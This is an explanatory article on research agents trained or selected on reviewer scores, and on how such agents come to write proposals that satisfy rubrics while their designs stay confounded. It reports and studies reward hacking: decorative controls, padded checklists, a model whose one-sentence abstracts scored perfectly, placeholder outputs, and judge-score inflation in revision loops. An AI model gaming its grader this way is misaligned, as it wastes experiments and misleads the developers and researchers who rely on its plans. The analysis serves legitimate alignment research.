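# Research agents that write proposals to satisfy design reviewers instead of answering the question

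## What is a proposal written to please its reviewer?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes research and sometimes runs it. Before anyone pays for a proposed experiment, a person or another model can score the plan, and developers can use the scores to select or train agents. This works as long as higher scores go with better experiments, but an agent can learn to include features of careful design, such as a control, a power analysis or an answer to every checklist item, in a study that still cannot answer its question.

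Researchers already use such agents in their daily work. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues define them as systems driven by a language model that carry out at least one stage of research and choose their own next step within it. This includes programs that only suggest ideas and programs that go from idea to manuscript. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study that used a game and a conveyor simulator, agents proposed and criticised the experiment designs, wrote the scripts and launched the runs. The human authors reviewed each design and locked it as a preregistration, a plan fixed before the data come in. People still seem to make the bigger decisions, at least at the largest developers. *rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' research judgement, cites a 2026 assessment by the AI evaluation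 organisation METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

A proposal is a plan for a study, written before any data exist. It sets out the question, the comparison, the measurements, the analysis and the decision rule, which states what the researchers will conclude from each possible outcome. A design reviewer is the person or model that judges the proposal. If the reviewer's score serves as a reward (the number that training or selection is meant to raise), the reviewer is called a grader. Graders are usually language models, and many score the text one item at a time against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted.

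*ReasFlow* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for applied mathematics, includes a scale for "design soundness". The grader rates an agent's experimental plan from 1 to 10, considering whether the baselines are appropriate, the metrics are clear, the plan includes ablation studies (runs that remove one component at a time) and the logic holds together. The top band is for highly rigorous plans with all of these elements "clearly defined", and the example of a minor gap is one missing baseline. The grader also sees the results, so it doesn't judge the plan purely in advance, but a design reviewer could use the same wording. Some of the criteria require thought about the particular study, but an agent can satisfy others by simply including the right element.

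### Why judge a plan before running it

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, concede that the best test of a plan would be to carry it out, but explain that this is rarely practical in training. Experiments are slow and expensive, fields such as medicine have no faithful simulator, and a half-trained model that learned by trial and error in the real world would waste resources and raise ethical problems. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, warn that automation without an early filter multiplies unsound studies along with good ones.

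Criticism is also often easier than invention. A thesis adviser who would never have thought of a student's experiment may still notice at once that it lacks a comparison group. Goel and colleagues modeled their approach on this kind of apprenticeship, and they made the grader's job even easier by giving it a list of requirements, drawn from a published paper, that the model writing the plan never saw. But Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, point out that the ability to produce can exceed the ability to judge, or the reverse, so skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

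### Plans that cannot answer their question

An inferential weakness is a fault in a research plan that prevents its result from supporting the intended conclusion, even if the researchers carry out the plan perfectly. Bugs and careless measurement are separate problems. Ho and colleagues define soundness in much the same way, as a design's capacity to test its hypothesis rigorously, regardless of whether the idea is novel or the hypothesis turns out to be true. They warn of experiments that "appear structurally correct but cannot support their intended conclusions".

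Ebadian and colleagues built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning proposals, each consisting of a plan reconstructed from a published paper and a copy with one planted fault. The faults included metrics that don't match the claim, set-ups that remove the situation in which the mechanism could help, comparisons in which one side gets more tuning, and test data that leak into the method. Confounded comparisons made up about a fifth of the planted faults, though this doesn't measure how often agents make that mistake. A typical proposal ran to about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words. A plan can therefore lose its ability to answer the question while keeping nearly everything a checklist would look for.

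*How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research, describes confounding as a mixing of effects, in which a researcher tries to relate one factor to an outcome but at least partly measures the effect of a third. A control is anything that rules out such a rival explanation. Researchers can hold the third factor equal in both groups, add a group that receives only the third factor, or measure it and adjust for it in the analysis. A decorative control appears in the proposal but rules out no rival explanation of the result.

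Statistical power deals with a different problem, which is chance. Two groups will differ a little by luck even if the treatment does nothing, so researchers set a significance level, conventionally 5%: the risk they accept of declaring an effect where none exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that does exist, and the convention is 80%. For two equal groups, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula

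n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, 0.84 to 80% power, and d is the effect in standard deviations, the usual spread between units. For d = 0.5 the answer is 63.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes to test whether a new training method produces better models than the old one. It plans to train 64 separate models with each method and writes that this gives about 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, which is correct. It also writes that the study "controls for model size", which is correct because all the models have the same architecture. But the data section says that the new method trains on a larger data set than the old one, so a difference in results could come from the data instead of the method.

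Now suppose that the new method has no effect and the extra data alone adds 0.3 standard deviations. The difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.177 for 64 per arm. The true difference is therefore 0.3/0.177 = 1.70 standard errors, and the test requires an observed difference of 1.96. By the normal approximation, the observed difference would exceed that threshold about 40% of the time, and the researchers would then report that the method works.

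A bigger study makes the false announcement more likely here, although it is the usual remedy for a doubtful finding. With 200 per arm, the standard error falls to 0.1, so the gap is three standard errors from zero and the false announcement occurs about 85% of the time.

| Units per arm | Significant result if both arms get the same data | Significant result if the new method gets more data | Typical 95% interval with more data on one side |
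|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5% | 40% | −0.05 to 0.65 |
| 200 | 5% | 85% | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 5% | over 99% | 0.21 to 0.39 |

The method's true effect is zero in every row. The interval in the last column narrows around 0.3, which is an effect of the data that is wrongly attributed to the method.

A positive result would also be weak evidence that the method works. In a clean study with 64 per arm, a significant result is about sixteen times as likely if the method has the hoped-for effect of 0.5 as if it has none (81% against 5%). With extra data in one arm, the ratio drops to about two and a half. With 200 per arm it is below 1.2, so a significant result in the larger study barely distinguishes a method that works from one that does not. A negative result could also mislead, because if the method lowered performance by 0.3, the extra data would cancel the loss and the two arms would look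 the same.

The same problems arise outside machine learning. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines systematic errors, including confounding, as errors that would remain in an infinitely large study, whereas random error shrinks as the study grows. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* reports a simulation with a weak confounder and no causal effect, in which the confidence interval narrowed as the sample grew and the estimate settled on a value above the true one. The power calculation in the agent's proposal gives the number of units the researchers need to detect a gap of a given size, but it has no bearing on what caused the gap. Naqvi and colleagues correctly describe sample size as "downstream of design".

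The control for model size is decorative because nobody was going to vary model size. In a study where the new method came with larger models, the same control would rule out a real confound. So a reviewer cannot tell whether a control is useful from the sentence that mentions it. The reviewer has to work out from the rest of the plan what else differs between the arms, and the plan may not make this obvious.

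The researchers could fix the design by training both arms on the same data, or by adding a third arm in which the old method gets the larger data set. They cannot keep the original design and adjust for data afterwards, because every unit with the new method also has the extra data, so no analysis can separate their effects. Adjustment can fail even when a confounder overlaps only partly with the factor of interest. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that when researchers adjust for a confounder they have measured imperfectly, the false positive rate can approach 100%. The rates were highest in large samples with moderately reliable measures.

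### Better plans, honest mistakes and fabrication

Revising a proposal in a way that raises its review score is fine if the new text changes what the study could show, as when an agent answers a reviewer's complaint by equalising the data. Training on review scores can improve proposals. After Goel and colleagues trained a model this way, machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's for 70% of research goals. The experts' preference is better evidence than the grader's own score, but they too judged the plans without seeing any results. One round of training may well produce both sounder designs and more additions that only please the reviewer, even within a single proposal. It therefore makes more sense to ask what each added control rules out than to sort whole proposals into genuine and fake.

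A graduate student who forgot about the data could write the same confounded proposal, word for word, and it would lead to the same wasted experiment. But the student's mistake has nothing to do with the reviewer, whereas the trained agent writes this way because such proposals have scored well before. This difference should matter over many rounds. Someone who makes mistakes at random will make some that the reviewer catches. Selecting for high scores makes those mistakes rarer but not the ones the reviewer misses, so the remaining faults should be concentrated where that reviewer is weakest. This is an inference from how selection works, and it still needs evidence from research proposals.

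Fabrication means asserting something false, such as a pilot study that nobody ran or a reference that does not exist. Every statement in the worked example is true, so a fact-checker could confirm the sample size, the power and the equal model sizes, and then pass the plan. Among human scientists, the line between fraud and poor design is less clear. Eisner (2018), in *Reproducibility of science*, began by separating fraud from poor design and analysis but ended by doubting that the distinction helps, arguing that someone who persists with methods known to produce errors has implicitly accepted a greater chance of misleading others. For research agents, that criticism seems to apply less to the model than to developers who keep rewarding a score after learning what it misses.

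### Selection without intent

An agent may know what its reviewer wants and set out to provide it, but a proposal can be "written to please" without that knowledge or intent. Ding and colleagues make the same point about p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting one that reaches significance. They write that an agent that does this is p-hacking "whether or not it represents the act to itself".

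The fullest version of the argument is about human laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation in which no scientist cheats. Some methods lead to more publications, and the laboratories that publish most pass their methods on to new ones. Over time, laboratories put less effort into rigour and the share of false findings rises. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description. They found a coding error that had distorted one result, on how often laboratories replicate earlier work, but the main conclusion held.

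That simulation needs variation, consequences and inheritance, and training on a review score supplies all three. An agent's drafts vary, the grader's scores determine which of them training reinforces, and the updated model reproduces their features in its next drafts. Selection alone does not determine whether methods improve or worsen. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, state that methods in human science worsen if success depends on high output and high output goes with less rigour. The equivalent condition for a research agent is that some features raise the score without making the design sounder. This can happen with language-model graders because they approve many flawed designs. An agent could then produce the confounded proposal without any notion of a reviewer, and a search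 of its reasoning for signs of deceit would find none.

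## How does a review score teach an agent to write such proposals?

Developers can use a review score in three ways. They can train the model on it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. They can also generate many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or have the agent revise a draft until the reviewer approves it. These last two methods change the final proposal but not the model. All three favor proposals with high scores, whether the points came from a better comparison or from one more item on the checklist.

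### From a rubric to a reward

An agent learns from a single number, so the developers first have to turn a list of criteria into one. The grader reads the plan and marks each criterion 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows:

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion and g is the grader's mark. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers faults, which have negative weights, and the plan gets credit for each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. If all the weights are positive and equal, the reward is the share of criteria that the plan meets.

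A plan meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a power analysis. It meets an absence-based criterion only if a fault is absent or a claim is correct, for example if nothing except the training method differs between the two arms. The score is a weighted average of both kinds, so a plan can make up for a fatal fault with enough minor merits. A human reviewer could reject a confounded study however good the rest of it was, but a weighted average can't do this unless someone adds a rule for it.

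### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on such a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces it to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use it with rubric rewards. Applied to research plans, one training step would go like this:

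1. The policy, which is the model in training, writes a group of plans for the same research question. Yang and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt.
2. The grader scores every plan in the group.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each plan's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the plan's advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to make plans with positive advantages more likely and plans with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one step can shift the probabilities.

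The procedure rewards or penalizes a plan only by comparing it with other plans that the same model wrote for the same question, so it has no absolute standard of quality.

Suppose the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine require the plan to include something, such as named baselines, a power analysis or a description of a control. The tenth requires the comparison to isolate the cause. The policy writes four plans, and the grader makes no mistakes.

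| Plan | Presence-based criteria met | Comparison isolates the cause | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, names everything | 9 of 9 | No | 0.9 | +1.63 |
| Sound, omits three items | 6 of 9 | Yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Flawed, omits three items | 6 of 9 | No | 0.6 | −0.82 |
| Flawed, omits three items | 6 of 9 | No | 0.6 | −0.82 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.122, so the flawed plan that names everything gets 0.2/0.122 = 1.63. The only plan that could answer the question gets zero, so the update doesn't make it more likely. Someone could add the three items it lacks without changing its comparison, whereas the top-scoring plan needs a different experiment.

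The example already assumes a perfect grader, so a better one wouldn't change the result, but giving the tenth criterion enough weight would. If that criterion has weight w and the others have weight 1, the flawed plan scores 9/(9 + w) and the sound plan scores (6 + w)/(9 + w). The sound plan scores higher only if w is greater than 3, which is more than a quarter of the total weight. The nine-to-one split is plausible, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that absence-based criteria carried 8.6% of the weight in a sample of medical and science rubrics.

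### What the policy picks up first

GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a plan the same advantage, so in the example, the sentence that assigns more data to the new method gets the same advantage as the power analysis. Over thousands of groups, the advantages for sentences that don't affect the score should average about zero. GRPO therefore teaches the agent to satisfy the listed criteria rather than to confound its experiments, and it discourages the confound only as much as the tenth criterion penalizes it.

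In this rubric, repairing the design adds as much to the score as including one more item, and including an item is usually easier. A power analysis reads much the same in every proposal, while an unconfounded comparison depends on what else differs between the arms in that study. Yang and colleagues make a related point about generic criteria, using the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. If a criterion appears in the rubrics for many prompts, training reinforces the shortcut on all of them. A policy trained on design rubrics would probably learn the reusable paragraphs before it learned to look for confounds, though this is an inference from the mechanism.

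What happens next depends on the grader and on which plans the policy still produces. Suppose that most plans now name all nine items but remain confounded, so that three plans in a group of four score 0.9. If the fourth is the sound plan with three omissions, it scores 0.7 and its advantage is −1.73. Its advantage was zero earlier, but training now discourages it because the other plans score higher on the checklist. If the fourth plan is sound and also names all nine items, it scores 1.0 and its advantage is +1.73, so training would favour the better design.

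So a rubric dominated by presence-based criteria need not produce unsound plans forever. Once every draft covers the checklist, only the tenth criterion separates their scores, and even a small difference counts because the algorithm divides score differences by the spread within the group. The textbook lists this as one of GRPO's biases, since advantages grow when scores are close together. It could help here, but only if the policy still sometimes writes an unconfounded comparison and the grader recognises it. If the grader also accepts the confounded comparison, all four plans score 1.0 and the sound one gets no advantage over the others.

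### The one-sentence abstract that scored 8 out of 8

*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model met every criterion and still failed at the task. The team wanted to generate synthetic biomedical abstracts that protect the privacy of the texts the model learned from. Each request specified eight attributes, including the research area, organism, type of experiment, sample size and goal. A second language model extracted the same eight attributes from the output, and the reward was the fraction that matched the request. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation, an older relative of GRPO that also makes high-reward outputs more likely.

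The model learned to write very short summaries, whereas the real abstracts in the data set average about 300 tokens. One summary was a single sentence about an experiment on memory and synaptic plasticity in fruit fly larvae, and it scored 8 out of 8. The words "experimentally evaluated" satisfied the criterion for laboratory work. The request called for a sample based on cell or animal replicates, and the grader accepted the mention of fruit flies because animal studies inherently rely on replicates. The request also called for no specific disease, and the sentence didn't mention one. During training, the summaries matched the requested attributes better, but their similarity to real abstracts fell sharply on a standard measure.

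Hu and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the grader checking each criterion independently. Most of its eight judgements are defensible, but no criterion required a full abstract. This wasn't a test of research plans, and none of the attributes concerned the quality of a design. The same problem applies to research plans, though, because an inferential weakness usually lies in how parts of a plan relate, as with the new training method that also got more data. A grader that checks criteria one at a time will miss such a fault unless one of them covers how those parts fit together.

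### Choosing the best of many drafts

A developer can get a similar effect without any training by asking the agent for a hundred drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of drafts.

A simple model shows how much of the improvement is real. Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its validity (how well the design can answer the question) and its appearance (everything else that affects the reviewer). The two are independent and normally distributed across drafts, with a standard deviation of 1 for validity and 2 for appearance. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 drafts scores about 2.24 × 2.51 = 5.6 points more than an average one.

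To find the gain in validity, consider a draft that scores s points above the average. Its expected validity is above average by

s × 1² / (1² + 2²) = s / 5

because independent normal components share any surplus in proportion to their variances. Of the 5.6 points, about 1.1 are validity and 4.5 are appearance. Appearance varies only twice as much as validity in terms of standard deviation, but it takes four fifths of the gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relation for agents that pick the best of several modifications to themselves, and identifies it with the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much of a selected advantage will reach the next generation.

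| Number of drafts | Gain in score | Gain in validity | Gain in validity if the reviewer could see validity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Selection does improve validity in this model. The winner of 100 drafts has, on average, higher validity than about 87% of unselected drafts. But a developer who treated the rise in score as a rise in quality would overstate the improvement fivefold. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 adds only 0.6 to validity.

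The result looks worse if a design must reach some minimum validity before it can answer its question. Suppose the minimum is two standard deviations above the average, which about one draft in 44 reaches. A batch of 100 then contains at least one such draft 90% of the time, but the highest-scoring draft is one of them only about 17% of the time. In most batches, the agent has written a plan that would work, but the developer chooses a different one because of the reviewer's score.

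Language-model judges seem to have more trouble picking the best of several candidates than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, had them pick a verified piece of work from a set that also contained four to seven versions with known failures. They were less accurate at this than at scoring the verified work against a single alternative. This would be expected if each additional flawed candidate gives the judge another chance to prefer flawed work.

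### When more selection makes the design worse

With independent normal components, selecting harder never lowers expected validity. It can do so under other assumptions.

Suppose that validity and appearance have correlation ρ. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then gains 2.51 × (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ) in validity. With ρ = 0.5 the gain is 1.9, since a draft that looks careful is also more likely to be careful. With ρ = −0.5 the gain is zero, although the score still rises by 4.3. With ρ = −0.8 the winning draft is 1.1 below average in validity. A negative correlation could arise under a strict word limit, where covering more checklist items leaves less space for reasoning about the comparison. It could also arise if reviewers mark down drafts in which the agent honestly admits weaknesses. The correlation for real agents and real reviewers has to be measured.

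A positive correlation is also less reliable under training than under selection. Among human proposals, a power analysis may go with sound design because careful researchers tend to write both. Someone choosing among existing proposals benefits from that correlation, but a model in training can learn to write the power analysis without the sound design, and the correlation then disappears.

The outcome also depends on how often extreme scores occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are much more common than in a normal one. As a crude example, suppose one draft in 100 contains wording that earns 20 extra points from the grader. In any batch with exactly one such draft, that draft wins, and on average it is no more valid than a draft picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version for training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error in the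 reward is light-tailed, loosening the limit on how far a model may move from its starting point lets true quality rise without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the original model. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. That is reassuring for those models, but a language model that reads a design for flaws may have different tails.

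Training can also make it easier for the agent to impress the reviewer. Suppose the agent learns new ways to do this, so that the standard deviation of appearance across its drafts rises from 2 to 4 while validity varies as before. The best of 100 drafts now gains 10.3 points in score but only 0.6 in validity. The gain in score has nearly doubled, while the gain in validity has almost halved. But if a short checklist is the only source of appearance and every draft comes to satisfy it, appearance stops varying and the remaining differences in score reflect validity. The problem is worst when there is no fixed limit to the ways an agent can impress the reviewer.

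### The early work on over-optimisation

Researchers measured this effect in general-purpose language models before anyone applied it to research plans. Discussions of it usually start with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how quickly this happens with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient quantity, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling,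 and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score that the team was optimising continued to climb. Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, d measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, before seeing results for larger numbers, and then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

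Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't explain the fall, since the gold score would then always rise along with the optimised one. They mostly blame a change in the kind of answer the reward model has to score. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then lengthens answers beyond the point where that holds. A design reviewer could go wrong in the same way if it learned its standards from human proposals, where listing controls took some thought, and then had to judge proposals from an agent that can list controls for any study.

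Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues also assumed that the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which is much harder to assume about today's agents. They warned that their formulas might fail once models could do this.

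Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their account the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence, the square of Gao and colleagues' d. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks making things worse. More feedback raises the ceiling very slowly. When feedback is the limit, doubling the gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the humans. They concluded that optimising against a reward model is much like choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, which gives some support to the simple model of validity and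 appearance.

These experiments used learned reward models, but the same curve appears with rubrics. Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps on questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. Models trained on research ideas have also exploited their rewards. One in *Debate as Reward* (2026) learned to output incomplete placeholder phrases.

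### Revising until the reviewer approves

In a revision loop, the reviewer explains what is missing, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. In 12 complete runs of *HLER* (2026), a system for economic research with human oversight, the most common first-round requests from reviewers were for additional robustness checks (10 runs), a clearer discussion of the identification strategy (8) and better descriptions of the variables (7). An identification strategy is an economist's argument that a comparison isolates a causal effect. Discussing it more clearly may change only the text, whereas an extra robustness check can change what a study is able to show.

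The reviewer's average score in those runs rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points, the credibility of the identification strategy by 1.4 and novelty by 0.3. The paper's explanation, that exposition is easier to improve than the underlying idea, is plausible. But the scores came from the same reviewer whose requests the agent was following, so the gain in credibility could reflect a better causal argument or a more persuasive account of the old one.

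*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's scores for college application essays with those of human readers. One copy of the model acted as the judge and another as the author. The judge scored each essay against a rubric and wrote comments, the author revised, and the cycle ran five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of the human readers, who thought the last versions had got worse. Human and model scores continued to rise together only on the rubric's grammar and punctuation section.

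Another copy of the same model, which saw each essay without the history of the exchange, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a language model as the judge. The inflation was clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier drafts and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores started rising in the later rounds. Both models are several generations old, and essays are not experiments, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The finding that the judge's scores can diverge from human scores without any update to the model's weights does carry over.

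Noise in the score makes this worse when the loop keeps only the revisions that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example that applies here. If a revision lowers a plan's quality by an amount e, and the measured change contains random error with a standard deviation of e, the loop will accept the revision about 16% of the time. The accepted revisions will appear to improve the plan by about 0.5e on average, though every one of them made it worse. An agent that proposes many revisions will therefore have some harmful ones accepted by any reviewer whose scores are noisy. A revision can also raise the score without changing anything of substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose loop overfitted to the judge's phrasing with a change that was "semantically vacuous, and metrically triumphant".

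One way to weaken the connection is to have one model comment and another score. *DeepInnovator* (2026) trains an agent to generate research ideas this way, to keep it from earning reward by echoing the comments, inserting keywords or padding the text. The agent then can't learn the scorer's preferences from the comments, but it can still learn them from the scores, as any policy trained with GRPO does.

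Some revision loops do seem to produce real improvement. *AppliedScientist* (2026) revised 30 human-written papers over several rounds of AI review, and the average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each. A separate AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, gave different absolute scores but showed the same upward trend, which the paper takes as evidence of genuine gains in quality. The 6.53 average is probably somewhat too high, because each paper's best round was chosen using the same scores that were reported, but this wouldn't explain the trend in the separate reviewer's scores. That trend makes it unlikely that the agent was merely exploiting one reviewer's quirks. It is weaker evidence that the research is sound, since two language models may well give higher scores for the same additions.

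## What happened when models were trained on scores for research plans?

In a study that appeared in December 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Goel and colleagues trained language models to write better research plans using only a review score as the reward. Experts mostly preferred the resulting plans. The team also recorded when the training score diverged from another grader's score, which is the closest thing so far to a direct observation of over-optimisation in research proposals. A second study, *Debate as Reward*, trained a model to write shorter research ideas and documented several ways the model earned rewards without producing good ideas.

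### Rubrics drawn from published papers

For each published paper, Goel and colleagues had a language model (Llama-4-Maverick) write up to three research goals describing a problem the researchers had faced. The model also wrote 15 requirements for a valid plan and a summary of what the researchers did. Another model (Claude-4-Sonnet) cut the requirements to ten and kept the best goal. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and the team built similar sets for medicine and for preprints in eight quantitative fields.

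The instructions for writing the rubrics called for the controls and confounders that any solution must deal with, so the rubrics could have targeted inferential weaknesses, but the example printed in the paper doesn't. The research goal in that example is to design a system that automatically rewrites software documentation so that language models can use the tools it describes. About half of the ten rubric items repeat requirements already in the goal, such as full automation. The others add features that the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising. No item requires a way to find out whether the new documentation works better than the old.

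The model in training, Qwen-3-30B, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, whose weights stayed fixed, did the grading and also saw the rubric and the summary of the published solution. It had to list the plan's weaknesses first, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient. Then, for each rubric item, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines:

1. It covers everything in the item.
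2. It is specific about how to do it.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It is well justified.
5. It costs no more money or effort than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item counted only if the grader found no violation, and the reward was the share of items that counted. This is stricter than a plain checklist, since a plan gets no credit for a control that the grader recognises as flawed. *PaperGym* (2026), a later project on the same task, also uses a frozen copy of the base model as grader. It averages the specific and general criteria separately, then takes a weighted average of the two, so a high score on one set can make up for a low score on the other.

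In early runs the plans grew much longer. Goel and colleagues had expected this, because a longer plan is likely to touch on more items and language-model judges tend to favour length. They put no limit on the model's reasoning but capped the plan at 750 words. A plan over the cap lost one point, which was also the highest possible reward. The cap stops the model from covering more items by writing more, but the model can still pack more into the same space.

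### What the experts preferred

The team recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and the trained model for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| Criterion | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
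| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. In the ICML version, Goel and colleagues add that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

The soundness result is the best evidence that training on a review score can improve the design itself. The experts were told that a confounded experiment is unsound and were asked which plan offered the more robust tests. But the same question also asked which investigation was more thorough, for example in checking for confounders, and a plan that names more confounders looks more thorough even if it doesn't deal with them. The experts also had only 45 minutes to compare the plans, rate the quality of ten rubric items, and decide whether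 each plan met each item.

Even paid experts with time to read the plans graded those items generously. They were told to reject an item if the plan had any relevant weakness, but they tended to accept any item the plan addressed at all. They credited the trained model's plans with 79.8% of the items and the original model's with 73.8%.

All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, and they favoured the trained model on 31 of those. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan at random with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals, split roughly 34 to 3. The experts agreed slightly less often than that, although tied scores may account for part of the difference. They clearly leaned towards the trained model, but there is little sign that they agreed on which of its plans were better.

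The two unfavourable results are consistent with each other. The original model violated the specificity guideline more than any other, and both graders found that specificity improved for much of the training. Yet the experts didn't find the trained model's plans any clearer to carry out. This may be because the model was fitting more components into 750 words. Goel and colleagues blame the training grader, which was poor at judging whether a plan was needlessly expensive or complicated.

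### One plan before and after training

For the documentation problem, the original model proposed to log every tool call a language model makes, look for mismatches with the documentation and have another model write corrections. Near the end, the plan includes the statement "We address key confounders" and lists false alarms, shifts in language models' behaviour and changes to the tools.

Two of these could confound the study. The plan tracks success rates over time, and these could rise because the language models or the tools had improved. But the listed remedies are adaptive sampling of the logs and documentation updates that follow the tool's version. These may help the system run, but they wouldn't show whether the documentation caused the improvement. The model wrote this plan before any training on rubrics. The prompt included an instruction to account for all confounders, and the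 model may simply have been following it.

The trained model's plan includes a better test, which sends 5% of new calls to the revised documentation and compares their success rate with that of the rest. Both versions are in use at the same time, so if the system picks the 5% at random, a change in the models or tools would affect both equally. One example can't show that training produced this improvement, but it matches the experts' observation that the trained model's plans often had more rigorous evaluations.

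The same plan also requires ">0.85 confidence and >10% improvement" on two internal measures before accepting a revision, and it adds a knowledge graph linking all the tools. It gives no reason for the thresholds. It also promotes a revision if the comparison gives a p-value below 0.05, but a system that continually tests revisions across many tools will pass some useless ones by chance. Useful and questionable additions can appear in the same paragraph, and both make the plan more specific.

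The graders' comments on the original plan show that a grader can credit a plan for a feature it only claims to have. The plan states that it needs no human annotation, but it scores revisions with a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro noticed the contradiction and rejected the item on full automation. Claude-4-Sonnet accepted it, citing the plan's own statement.

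### The split near step 120

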